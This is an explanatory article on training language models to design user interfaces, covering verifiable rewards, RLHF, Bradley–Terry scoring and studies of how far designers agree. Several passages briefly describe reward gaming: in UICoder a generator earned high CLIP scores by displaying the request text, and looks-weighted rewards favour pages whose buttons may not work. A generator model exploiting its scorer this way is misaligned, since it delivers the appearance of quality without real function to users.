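# Training AI on work that is hard to verify: interface design and user experience

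## How models learn from scores, and why interface quality is hard to score

User interface design covers what a person sees and operates on a screen, such as layout, text, colour, buttons and forms. User experience is broader and covers how things go for that person, including whether they finish what they came to do and whether they would come back. Large language models can write the code for whole websites and apps from a short description, and their developers want the results to be well designed as well as working. Training a model to write working code is comparatively well understood, because a program can run the code and report what happened. Training it to design well is harder, because nobody has written a program that can tell a well-designed screen from a mediocre one nearly as reliably.

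### The training loop

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text in very large collections of web pages and other writing. Developers then usually train them to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning tends to come after that, and it gives the model a score for its own output instead of an example to copy.

In each round of training, a developer gives the model a new request, such as building the checkout page of an online shop. The model, called the generator from here on (papers often call it the policy), writes several versions of the page. Each version gets a score. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the generator's internal numbers so that it becomes more likely to write pages like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write pages like the others.

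Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each score with the scores of other attempts at the same request. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a small model to build websites, with 16 versions for each request. Suppose four checkout pages score 0, 2, 3 and 3. The average is 2, and the adjusted scores are about −1.6, 0, +0.8 and +0.8. Training then makes the model less likely to produce pages like the first and more likely to produce pages like the last two. If all four pages had scored 3, every adjusted score would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. The scorer therefore has to distinguish between attempts at the same request, which may be quite similar.

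The score is easiest to trust when a program can compute it reliably. Such a score is called a verifiable reward. In *Lecture 5* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of a model asked to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. A test checks that the tenth number is 55. If the code passes its tests, the reward is 1, and nobody has to read the code.

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Andrej Karpathy describes a similar idea in terms of how far an AI can "practice" a task. Wei lists five properties that help: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions are easy to rank by quality. As evidence, he points out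 that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and have so far been solved. This is suggestive, but Wei also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record partly reflects what researchers found convenient to measure.

One of Wei's examples is a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though any layperson can quickly check that it works. It is much less obvious that a layperson can quickly check whether it is well designed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a "verification gap" in open-ended tasks generally, which the success of verifiable rewards in mathematics and coding exposed.

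### Asking people to compare

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to address that gap. It uses the same loop and, as Lambert notes, the same algorithms, but the score comes from a model of what people like.

Two OpenAI projects set the pattern for training models on human preferences. In 2020 the company wanted better summaries of Reddit posts. Its *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explains that a good summary is hard to define without human input. About 80 contractors helped by choosing the better of two summaries of the same post. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same steps to requests of every kind and called the result InstructGPT.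 People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI said in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that it used preferences because the problems were complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them.

Verifiable rewards have since driven much of the progress in reasoning, but models trained heavily on them still use large amounts of RLHF, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. DeepSeek, for example, added a reward model in a second step of training its R1 reasoning model, according to an online discussion of the R1 paper, *Why not train reasoning models with RLHF*.

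Raters are often asked to compare two outputs rather than score each one, because scoring requires a scale that everyone uses in the same way. One person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3, and the same person may grow stricter over an afternoon. In an earlier OpenAI project, for example, labellers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. Comparisons need no shared scale, and they are also less work for the rater. *UICoder* (Wu, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), an Apple project on generating app screens, used pairwise votes because they greatly reduce cognitive load, even though it would need more of them. People can also often tell which of two answers is better when they could not have written either, which Lambert names as one of the core intuitions for why preference data works so well.

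Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of one request, two outputs, and a label for the better output. Raters can produce several pairs at once by ranking more than two outputs. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Lambert stresses that the chosen output is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong. For example, a valid pair can consist of two ugly checkout pages.

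To turn choices into scores, researchers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give output A the score rA and output B the score rB. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores 1 more than B, it is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Training starts with the choices people made and adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula makes those choices likely. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and a checkout page with a score of 6 is good or bad only by comparison with other pages.

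### One checkout page

A program can check some qualities of a checkout page conclusively, such as whether its code builds. It can also calculate the contrast ratio between text and its background from their two colour values. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual standard for making sites usable by disabled people, set a minimum ratio of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text.

Checking whether a customer can buy something is harder, because a person or a program has to try it. A computer-use agent, an AI model that clicks and types as a person would, can enter a test card and look for the confirmation, but this is only a partial check. If the agent fails, the button may be broken or the agent may have overlooked it. Even if the agent succeeds, a hurried person on a small phone might have given up.

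A person still has to judge other qualities, such as whether the page draws attention to the total and the pay button first (designers call this visual hierarchy), whether the message about a declined card sounds helpful or accusing, and whether the spacing and alignment look finished. Nobody can tell on the day the page goes live whether customers will trust it with their card details or return next month, because only their behavior over time shows this.

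Wei's first four properties give a rough idea of how these qualities compare as material for training:

| Quality of the page | Do people agree on the answer? | Time for one check | Many checks at once? | Does the result track the quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It builds; contrast meets the standard | Yes | Seconds | Yes | Very closely |
| A purchase goes through | Yes | Longer: many clicks, each needing a model | Yes, at a price | As well as the agent can operate a page |
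| Hierarchy, tone, polish | In part | A person's attention each time | Only with more people | Loosely |
| Trust, return visits | Mostly | Weeks or months | Only with enough customers | Loosely, since prices and delivery matter too |

### Why design and trust resist scoring

A request for a checkout page may have many acceptable answers. One shop may do well with a single long form and another with three short steps, and either form can have many decent layouts. Partly for this reason, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) chose to collect comparisons from designers in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*. A program that scored pages by their similarity to one reference page would give low scores to good pages that looked different.

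Written design rules are also of limited help in scoring interfaces. Wu and Swearngin's team argue that much of good design is tacit knowledge, and that applying general heuristics takes experience with subtle trade-offs. For example, making the pay button larger helps until it crowds out the delivery date. *UICoder* used its own team members as raters, who had doctorates and expertise in human–computer interaction, because their design training would have been difficult to put into instructions for anonymous crowdworkers. If experts cannot explain a standard in a page of instructions, a programmer has little to turn into code. Rubrics, or written lists of criteria, capture some of this knowledge, but not all of it.

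Some aspects of an interface's quality appear only during use or long afterwards. A screenshot shows the checkout page at rest, but not what happens when the postcode is wrong or how the page behaves while the bank takes eight seconds to reply. Effects on trust and return visits take even longer to appear. They resemble Wei's example of a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to verify. A generator needs a score for each of 16 versions, many thousands of times over, so waiting a month for each score is impractical. Data on trust and return visits would also reflect everything else the shop did, not just the effect of the page.

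Customers' tastes also differ, and designers often disagree about which of two screens is better. OpenAI said in 2020 that RLHF can train a model towards a well-defined idea of good behaviour but cannot decide what that idea should be. Lambert goes further in *Lecture 8* and questions whether a score can represent preferences. They drift, they depend on how the question is framed, and a reward model reduces many of them to a single number. In complicated cases they can be circular. Suppose people prefer checkout page A to B for its clarity, B to C for its warmth, and C to A for its speed. No set of scores in the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce all three choices, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The formula will still return scores that look as exact as any others.

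### UICoder: a compiler and an image model as teachers

The *UICoder* project, from 2023 and 2024, is an unusually clear example of training only on what a machine can check, though its models are long out of date. The team started with StarChat-Beta, an open model whose training data included almost no SwiftUI, the toolkit for building interfaces on Apple's platforms. In each round, the model wrote between 100,000 and 200,000 programs from descriptions of app screens. The team discarded every program that failed to compile, then used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare a screenshot of each remaining program with its description. It kept the best matches, removed near-duplicates, and trained the model on the programs that were left. This method is cruder than GRPO because the model imitates its own best attempts, but the scores play the same role.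 At the start, only 0.4% of the programs got through.

After several rounds, the share of programs that compiled rose from 3% to 79%, close to GPT-4's 81%. The average CLIP score rose from 0.33 to 0.40, against 0.42 for GPT-4. Six members of the team made about 3,000 blind comparisons between screenshots from different models. The resulting Elo rating, which works like a Bradley–Terry score, rose from 773 to 1,099, against 1,189 for GPT-4.

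Much of the large rise in Elo ratings must reflect better syntax rather than better design, because a program that did not compile lost its comparison automatically, and the original model's programs failed to compile 97% of the time. Wu and colleagues report that the screens still had overflowing text, poor contrast, poor style, and controls that some users could not operate. CLIP could identify whether a screen was broadly relevant to its description and detect large differences in quality, but it was poorly equipped to compare subtle design choices, perhaps because few of its training images were screenshots of interfaces. It was also given only the default state of each screen. Early on, it sometimes gave a high score to a screen that merely displayed the text of the request, and the team had to change the scoring formula. The compiler check treated a program with one error and a program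 with fifty as equally bad, which could lead the model to write very simple screens that were less likely to fail.

In their 2025 designer study, which shares several authors with *UICoder*, Wu and colleagues describe the earlier training as effective for syntax but less so for design. The remaining faults include poor contrast, though, which a program can largely check. The training loop did not correct it because nobody had added a contrast check. Some parts of design that seem unverifiable may therefore only lack a check that nobody has written yet. Wei makes the general point that work done in advance, such as writing test cases, can make a task more verifiable.

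### Rewards that mix checks and judgement

Lambert calls the clean division between RLHF and verifiable rewards useful for teaching but rare in practice. Nearly all recent systems for training models to build web pages, for example, add the two kinds of score together, and the weights given to each score matter a good deal.

*WebVibe* (2026) uses one of the simplest formulas. A page that does not render gets 0. Otherwise, half the score is the share of navigation and widget checks the page passes, and half is an AI model's rating of how closely it resembles a reference design. A checkout page that passes eight of ten checks and is rated 0.6 for resemblance scores 0.7. Resemblance is easier to score than beauty because the judge only has to compare two pictures, but this method treats the reference as the only right answer. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity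 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each step of an interaction, giving 40% of the reward for a stable and readable display, 25% for clear feedback, 25% for whether the click or keystroke reached its target, and 10% for progress with the task, such as getting nearer to a completed order on the checkout page.

Jiang and colleagues give the most explicit reasons for not testing function directly. They argue that an agent clicking through every site would be too expensive for training, and that its mistakes would make the scores noisy. They also recognise that a page can look perfect but have buttons that do nothing. Under their compromise, a site with missing files or a failed build gets 0. If the site renders, the AI model GPT-4o awards up to 5 points, based on screenshots, for layout, colour, typography and fit with the request. Running without errors adds 0.1, as does setting out the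 reasoning in the required format. GPT-4o's rating therefore accounts for 5 of the 5.2 available points. When the team gave error-free running more weight, the results generally got worse.

The gains were uneven, and the pattern matches the reward. The share of sites that rendered rose from 31% to 96%, and the average score for looks rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 5. The share that passed functional checks, which an agent carried out after training, rose from 1.6% to 29%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, also scored 3.9 for looks but passed 58% of the time. Most of the functional gain came before reinforcement learning, when the team trained the model to imitate 600 examples by GPT-4.1. That step raised the pass rate to 20% but left the share of sites that rendered at 31%. Reinforcement learning made its biggest difference to rendering, where failure left a site with no reward.

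The score for looks needs more caution because GPT-4o assigned it both during training and in the final evaluation. As a check, three experienced front-end developers rated 101 of the sites for function and appearance, and their ratings correlated fairly strongly with the reward (0.76). But the benchmark has 101 tasks, so each site was presumably built for a different request, and a judge can do well on such a set by separating the plainly good sites from the plainly bad ones. GRPO training requires the judge to rank 16 attempts at the same request, such as a checkout page, and the correlation doesn't show how well it can do that.

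## How far designers agree on which design is better

Researchers usually test an automated judge of interface design by checking whether it makes the same choices as professional designers. The more the designers disagree with one another, the less useful this test is. If two designers disagree about which of two checkout pages is better, no judge can match both of them, and a reward model trained on their choices will receive contradictory labels.

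### Twenty designers and 600 pairs

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, had 20 designers judge the same pairs of mobile screens, so their choices could be compared directly. The researchers used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce four versions of a screen from each of 100 written descriptions. Each set of four made six pairs, for a total of 600 pairs and 12,000 judgements. For each pair, a designer chose the better screen and said whether it was "much better", and could not call a tie. The designers were told to give their personal preference, not to predict what users would like, and a different question might have produced more agreement.

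Two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time on average. Two people flipping coins would manage 50%. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

kappa = (0.624 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.248

The chance level is 0.5 because the designers chose the first and second screens about equally often (49% and 51%). Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that handles many raters, was also 0.248.

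When Peng and colleagues also counted strength of preference, agreement fell to 38.6%, partly because designers had very different ideas of what "much better" means. One used the two strong options for 0.2% of pairs and another for 94%. A reward model trained on these labels without adjustment would learn about how emphatic each designer is as well as about the screens.

Peng and colleagues report that 28.5% of comparisons have a pairwise disagreement rate of 96% or more, but they do not define the rate. The 96% is consistent with a share of the maximum possible disagreement. With 20 designers, that maximum is a 10–10 vote, which puts 100 pairs of designers on opposite sides, and a 12–8 vote puts 96 pairs on opposite sides. The rate cannot be a share of all pairs, because 20 designers form 190 pairs and 100 is only 53% of them. If the rate is a share of the maximum, the designers split 12–8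 or closer on a little over a quarter of the comparisons.

The same three researchers published the same agreement figures again in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026). The later paper calls its dataset new, but it is almost certainly the same data rather than a replication. The numbers of participants, pairs and judgements are the same, as are the two generators, and the statistics match to the second decimal place. According to the first paper, all the designers had at least a year of professional experience, but according to the second, they ranged from students with one introductory course to people with design-related jobs. If the second description is right, inexperience may account for some of the disagreement.

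### The ceiling on accuracy

A simple model shows what 62.4% agreement means for an automated judge. Suppose that every pair has a screen that most designers prefer, and that each designer independently picks it with probability p. Two designers agree when both pick it or both pick the other one, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.624

This gives p ≈ 0.75. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a single designer's label only about 75% of the time. A judge that scores 65% against single designers' labels is therefore about 10 points below the maximum, which is 75% rather than 100%.

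If p is 0.75, a single designer picks the design most designers prefer 75% of the time. A majority vote of three designers picks it about 84% of the time and a vote of five about 90%, though five votes cost five times as much as one.

The model's weak point is its assumption that all pairs are equally hard. If they were, about 4% of pairs, or 24 of the 600, would have split 10–10 or 11–9, but 106 did. Asking another hundred designers about these pairs might only confirm that the profession is divided on them.

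The ceiling on a predictor's accuracy is also lower when some pairs are harder to judge than others. If half of the pairs divided designers evenly, and each designer picked the majority's choice 85% of the time on the other half, average agreement would still be about 62.4%, but a perfect predictor of the majority would match a single designer only 68% of the time. So 75% is the highest ceiling consistent with the agreement figure. In the later paper by Peng and colleagues, mild preferences matched the majority's choice 66.9% of the time and strong ones 77.7%, which puts the actual ceiling at about 70%. This estimate is slightly too high because each designer's own vote counted towards the majority.

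### Where designers agree, and why they split

Agreement varied a good deal with the type of screen. Designers agreed most on forms, followed by lists, phone diallers and search screens at 66% to 68%. They agreed least on terms pages, cameras, media players and login screens. The figures in the last two columns below are calculated by applying the simple model to each agreement rate, so they are upper estimates.

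| Screens | Two designers agree | A perfect predictor of the majority matches one designer | A vote of five finds the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms | 72% | 83% | 96% |
| All 600 pairs | 62% | 75% | 90% |
| Terms, camera, media player, login | About 55% | About 66% | About 78% |

This should help somewhat in training a model on checkout pages, which are mostly forms. Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree more about structured layouts with a clear main action, and less about visually complex or multifunctional screens. That explains the high agreement at the top of the table better than the low agreement at the bottom, because terms pages and login screens are among the simplest in an app. Perhaps when four login screens are all competent, designers choose between them mostly by taste. The ranking may also be unstable, because it is based on only about five requests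 for each of the 20 screen types.

To find out why designers disagreed, the team asked them to explain their choices on the 106 most contested pairs. Thirteen designers wrote 1,378 explanations, which GPT-5 then grouped. Designers often noticed the same feature but wanted opposite things from it. On a screen offering a paid upgrade, some found a light theme more legible and trustworthy, while others thought a dark one looked more premium. On a Bible app, some liked the decorative imagery, while others wanted a plainer layout that kept attention on the task. Designers also disagreed about how much information to show at once, and whether to make one main button stand out or make more features easy to reach. On a checkout page, for example, one designer might want little more than the total and the pay button, while another might also want to see the delivery options and returns policy.

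These explanations suggest real differences in taste, but designers might have invented reasons for choices they made on a whim. In the later paper, designers could revise their choices while writing their explanations, and they left 92.7% unchanged. If the original choices had been close to random, a fresh judgement would have reversed about half of them. However, the designers could see their earlier choices, and people tend to stick with an answer when asked to defend it.

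Peng and colleagues also tested whether the same designer gives similar reasons on unrelated screens. They repeatedly divided the requests into two random halves and scored each designer's leanings in each half. The correlation between halves was 0.92 for readability versus polish and 0.84 for simplicity versus completeness. But these two scores only record which idea a designer's explanations emphasise, and some people may write about readability whichever design they choose. The scores for imagery and for light or dark themes record what the designer favoured. Their correlations were weaker, at 0.68 and 0.53, and the theme score was based on only about seven designers. Designers' tastes are probably stable to some extent, but the data do not show how much.

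### Other panels of designers

Other studies have found limited agreement too. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), designers who could try out pairs of generated websites reached an alpha of 0.308 on which was more usable. The researchers had expected a fair amount of disagreement because the same model had built both sites from the same request, so they were likely to be similar.

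Designers might agree more about pages that differ more, but training depends on comparisons between similar pages, since the GRPO algorithm learns from differences between attempts at the same request. Preparing the raters may also help them agree. In *AUV-Bench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had three professional designers rate each of 1,395 web pages on eight criteria, including colour and layout. The designers worked from shared criteria and looked at example pages so that they would use the five-point scale consistently. The team then averaged the ratings that passed its quality checks.

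*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) covers graphic design, such as posters, logos and social media posts. (Anthropic has an unrelated benchmark with the same name.) Two panels of five professionals ranked the outputs of four image generators on nine criteria, with 80 requests for each criterion. The paper reports agreement as Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average across the criteria is about 0.15, meaning two designers agreed on 57.6% of pairs. That is lower than in *DesignPref*, even though the *TASTE* designers had 4 to 10 years of experience. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the result is evidence against the idea that disagreement comes mainly from junior raters.

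Designers agreed least on colour harmony, at about 55%, and most on whether the requested text appeared correctly, at about 61%, though this is much closer to a matter of fact. Zhu and colleagues applied the same measure to existing data on other subjects. The designers agreed about as much as members of the public ranking sushi, and rather less than people comparing AI-generated images in a more photographic style.

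The five designers split 3–2 on 46.6% of the pairs. Random voting would produce that split on 62.5%, so the designers shared some preferences, but not strongly. To test whether the disagreement came from noise or from factions with different tastes, Zhu and colleagues looked for circular majorities, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Random rankings would produce one in about 21% of requests, and the designers produced them in between 6% and 15%, depending on the criterion. They conclude that the designers have a weak common order of preference with individual noise, and no factions.

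The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Designers could be split into two camps without producing any circular majorities. In a panel of five, one camp must have at least three members, and if they agree with each other, the majority follows their ranking. A circle requires at least three different rankings. The test is therefore evidence against unrelated tastes, but it could easily miss a division between, for example, designers who like dense layouts and designers who like sparse ones.

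The paper also overestimates human accuracy. It reports that a single designer matches the panel's majority 74.1% of the time and treats this as the ceiling for a model. But it counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority, and on that measure five people flipping coins would score 69%. A fairer calculation from the published vote splits, which compares each designer with the other four and counts a 2–2 tie as half a match, gives about 60%. A small model that the team trained on the data matched the panel's majority 61.1% of the time, so it may already be about as accurate as a single designer, rather than 13 points worse as Zhu and colleagues report.

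### What a rubric changes

People can agree much more often when they have a rubric to refer to. For *WebDevJudge*, a benchmark that tests AI judges of web development, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two people compare 100 pairs of working websites. The two could call a tie, and they agreed on 65% of the pairs. The team then wrote rubrics for 50 pairs, breaking each request down into yes-or-no items about what the site should contain and do. Annotators who had these rubrics agreed 92% of the time. With rubrics written by an AI model, agreement was 90%.

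Most of the improvement involved ties. With ties excluded, the annotators agreed 91.3% of the time without a rubric and 95.5% with one. So their disagreements had mostly been about when two sites were close enough to call equal. Settling that question does remove a kind of noise, but the annotation guidelines may account for part of the improvement, since they told annotators to state a preference whenever they could see an important difference.

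It is still surprising that two people agreed on 91% of untied pairs without a rubric, when Peng and colleagues' designers agreed on only 62%. Allowing ties explains some of the gap, because it removes close cases that Peng and colleagues' designers had to decide. The two websites in each pair probably also differed in more obvious ways. They came from a public arena in which two different models answer each request, and one site may have worked better. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, both with backgrounds in software engineering, so they may have had similar ideas of what makes a good website.

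The team also chose requests that suited this kind of judgement. It used an AI model to score each request from 0 to 10 on how much interaction it called for, and dropped anything below 8. The scoring instructions give a request for a unique and incredibly beautiful design as an example of a 3, and one for a site selling craft chocolate bars as a 5. The team's guidelines then told annotators to put working features ahead of looks unless the request asked for a focus on design, and to let the rubric decide difficult cases.

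The rubric therefore seems to have both removed noise and changed what people were judging. Two annotators with the same list will nearly always agree on whether a checkout page has a field for a discount code. They may still disagree about whether the page looks trustworthy, but if that isn't on the list, the agreement rate won't reflect it. A useful test would be whether the rubric made annotators agree more often with the people who had requested the websites and voted on them. Without a rubric, annotators matched those votes 77.4% of the time, excluding ties. Li and colleagues do not report the equivalent figure for annotators who used the rubric.

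### Averaging designers or modelling each one

A developer who regards disagreement as error can collect several votes on each pair and train on the combined result. Zhu and colleagues recommend soft labels, which keep the proportions of the vote instead of reducing it to a single winner. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model then learns a score difference of about 0.4 from a 3–2 vote and about 1.4 from a 4–1 vote. When the votes split almost evenly, the model learns to score the two designs about equally, which is more accurate than declaring a winner by one vote.

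Averaging works less well if the disagreement is a matter of taste, because it repeatedly overrules the same people. If most people prefer sparse screens, collecting more votes won't help someone who likes dense ones. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* argues that disagreement between creative professionals reflects differences in taste rather than measurement error, and that evaluations should record it separately from the points on which they agree. Contra Labs, the company behind that benchmark, also supplied the designers for *TASTE*, which drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

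Whether to design for most people's preferences or one person's also depends on who will see the result. A shop usually shows every customer the same checkout page, so it has good reason to choose the version most people prefer. Learning one person's preferences is much more useful when an assistant generates a new screen just for that person.

Modelling individual designers has so far improved predictions slightly. In *DesignPref*, models trained on one designer's labels predicted that designer's choices slightly better than a model trained on everyone's. In the later paper, Peng and colleagues tried to predict individual choices with far less data from each designer. Their method was right 61.1% of the time when it predicted a designer's choices from those of the other 19, and 62.05% of the time when it also used eight of the designer's own choices.

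That gain of about one point is small compared with the gap between 61% and the 70% or so that a perfect predictor of the majority would reach. For now, predicting designers' shared preferences better seems to offer more improvement than adding a handful of personal choices. In principle, a personal model could score well above 70%, since its limit is how consistently one designer chooses. Neither paper measured that consistency by showing designers the same pairs again with their earlier answers hidden.

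Peng and colleagues also tested their method on 12 new people. Each described their tastes in writing and made eight choices between pairs of screens. For each of 20 requests, the system generated 16 screens based on the written description and picked the one it predicted the person would like best. Its picks won 60% of their comparisons with those of other methods. The picks of an AI model that chose from the same 16 screens using only the written description won 51%. This result is more encouraging than the one-point gain in prediction, but the system also used the new person's eight choices and the labels from the 20 earlier participants, which the AI model did not have. The study did not test a version that used the earlier labels alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from personal taste.

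## What to ask designers for: rankings, comments, sketches or edits

Choosing between two finished screens is a small part of a designer's job. On average, the 21 designers in Wu and colleagues' Apple study estimated that they spend 9% of their working time on tasks like ranking, 26% on written comments, 26% on marking up screens and 33% on editing designs directly. The study compared all four activities as ways to collect training data.

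### Four routes to a preference pair

The team started with about 200 descriptions of app screens. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote 32 web pages for each description. The team kept the eight that scored highest with *UIClip* (2024), a model that rates the design quality of screenshots. This removed many of the obviously bad pages, so designers could focus on subtler faults. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each form of feedback, in random order.

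To give a ranking, a designer chose the better of two pages made from the same description, or the better starting point for repairs if both were poor. Each choice can be used as a preference pair without conversion.

For comments, a designer looked at a single page and typed a list of criticisms. Qwen2.5-Coder then used the list and the page's code to rewrite the page. The team labelled the new version as better than the original without asking the designer to confirm it.

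To sketch, designers in this study drew a box or placed a point on a screenshot of the page and attached a comment to it. A program found the part of the page that overlapped most with each mark, and Qwen2.5-Coder received the comment together with the code for that part. The team again labelled the rewritten page as the better one.

For an edit, the designer opened the page in a design program, changed it by hand and uploaded the result. The edited page and the original formed the pair.

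### Speed and agreement

In equal amounts of time, the designers produced 1,063 rankings, 181 sketches, 152 sets of comments and 64 edits. A ranking took about 12 seconds, a sketch about 1.2 minutes, a set of comments about 1.45 minutes and an edit 3.45 minutes. Sketching was probably faster than commenting because designers could point at a button instead of describing where it was. When sketching, they wrote shorter comments than in the commenting task (42 characters against 87) but made more of them per page (2.7 against 1.9).

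Six members of the research team, all experts in human–computer interaction, then judged a sample of pairs from all four forms. They did not know which form a pair came from or which screen was labeled better. Their choices matched the label on 49.2% of the ranked pairs, which is no better than chance. The figure was 57.3% for comments, 63.6% for sketches and 76.1% for edits.

The judges made 695 choices. If these were divided evenly among the four kinds of feedback, each percentage is based on about 174 choices and has a margin of error of about 7 points. Edits therefore have a solid lead over rankings, but the result for comments is barely distinguishable from chance, and sketches are not clearly better than comments. The margin for edits is somewhat wider, because 174 choices about only 64 pairs must include many repeat judgments of the same pair.

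It is also unclear why sketches might do better than comments. Wu and colleagues suggest that the marks helped the model find the right part of the page. But sketches also tended to produce specific requests, such as making a piece of text larger, while comments were often as broad as "the screen has poor information hierarchy". A model can carry out a specific request much more easily, with or without a mark.

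Wu and colleagues point out that stronger models should be better at applying broad comments. Since March 2026, AI agents have been able to create and change files directly in Figma, a popular design program. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on this, with tasks that averaged nine screens each. The models worked from a written brief, not a designer's comments, so the results do not show how far the 57.3% would rise. But if a model could apply comments as well as a designer makes edits, comments would offer the same quality in less than half the time.

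### Two flawed screens, or two repairs of one screen

Wu and colleagues think rankings did badly because a forced choice discards most of what a designer knows. They give the example of a checkout screen where the total is hard to find. In a ranking task, the designer compares it with another generated screen, which may have the same problem or a new one. The designer can see what is wrong with both screens and how to fix them, but can only record which is less bad. Another designer who is more bothered by a different fault may choose the other screen, which gives the reward model contradictory labels.

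If the same two designers repair the screen instead, one might highlight the total in colour while the other moves it to an emptier area. Each repair produces a preference pair in which the repaired page beats the original, and both pairs can be correct. *LikeThis! Empowering App Users to Submit UI Improvement Suggestions Instead of Complaints* (2026) similarly did not treat designers' suggested fixes as the correct answers in its evaluation, because one issue can have several valid fixes. A repair can also give the generator an example it would rarely have produced, whereas rankings can only compare pages it already makes.

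This argument works best for faults that designers agree on. When designers differ in taste, as those in *DesignPref* did over light and dark themes, their edits can conflict just as their rankings would. One may turn a light checkout page dark while another turns a similar dark page light. Edits also don't show which of two good repairs is better, and a reward model has to judge that too.

### How much of the gap comes from easier pairs

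The ranked pairs were unusually hard because both pages had already passed the *UIClip* filter, so Wu and colleagues expected lower agreement than in earlier work. In that earlier work, designers who ranked pairs for *UIClip* reached an alpha of 0.37, or roughly 68% agreement if there were no ties. That figure is based on only ten pairs, but the designers in *DesignPref* agreed on 62% of 600 pairs. If unfiltered pairs had produced similar agreement in Apple's study, the 27-point gap between rankings and edits would have been about half as large, or perhaps smaller.

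The pages that designers edited had passed the same filter, but the judges compared each edited page only with its original. A designer had spent more than three minutes removing the original's faults, so it is unsurprising that the judges usually preferred the edited version.

The judges also made forced choices, picking one of two screens just as the designers had in the ranking task, and they chose the edited page 76% of the time. So forced choices can be fairly consistent when the two screens differ in the right way. The advantage of edits may come mostly from the pairs they create, and less from how designers express their opinions.

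Comments and sketches provide some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. They also pair a repaired page with its original, yet agreement was much lower than for edits. The comparison is therefore easy only when the repair is good. The difference between 57% and 76% probably reflects how faithfully each method turned a designer's wishes into a page.

Twelve seconds is very little time to read a description and compare two plausible screens, and the designers might also have agreed more with the judges if they had spent a minute on each pair. The judges belonged to the team that was testing the new methods. Independent designers would have been a better panel because the team members, although they judged blind, may sometimes have recognised a page that a person had edited.

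High agreement doesn't guarantee that a pair is useful. Wu and colleagues note that a developer could pair the output of a very strong model with that of a very weak one. Judges would nearly always agree about such pairs, but a reward model would learn little from them about subtle differences. Edited pairs are more useful because the two pages differ only where the designer changed something. If the designer only moved the total on a checkout page, the label can only be about the total's position. Two independently generated pages may differ in layout, colour and wording at once, and the label does not show which of these mattered.

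### Quantity against quality

A rough calculation can compare many noisy labels with a few good ones. Of every 100 edited pairs, the judges agreed with about 76 and disagreed with 24, a surplus of 52. Multiplying the surplus for each form of feedback by the number of pairs designers produced gives about 33 for edits, 49 for sketches, 22 for comments and slightly less than zero for rankings. Sketches score highest on this measure because the designers made nearly three times as many sketches as edits.

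The result for rankings is very sensitive to the agreement rate. If the true rate were 52%, well within the margin of error, the surplus would be about 43. At 57% it would be about 149, far more than for any other form of feedback. But when Wu and colleagues trained models on each form, sketches and edits helped while rankings and comments did not, so the rankings in this study probably contained very little usable information.

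Rankings are quick enough that a developer can also collect several votes on each pair. If agreement were 57%, the simple model from the previous section implies that five votes would find the majority's choice about 82% of the time. Five rankings take about a minute of designers' time, less than a third of the time for one edit. But voting cannot help if the designers have no shared preference, as an agreement rate of 49.2% suggests. Before deciding what to collect, a developer could quickly check for a shared preference by having several designers rank the same 50 pairs.

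An edit also contains more information than the preference pair that Apple's team took from it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train writing assistants on edits. A model can learn to imitate the edited version, to prefer it to the original, or to reduce the amount of editing people need to do. Imitation works poorly if the person fixed only some of the problems, but the edited version is still better than the original. The amount of editing shows how bad the original was, which a preference pair leaves out.

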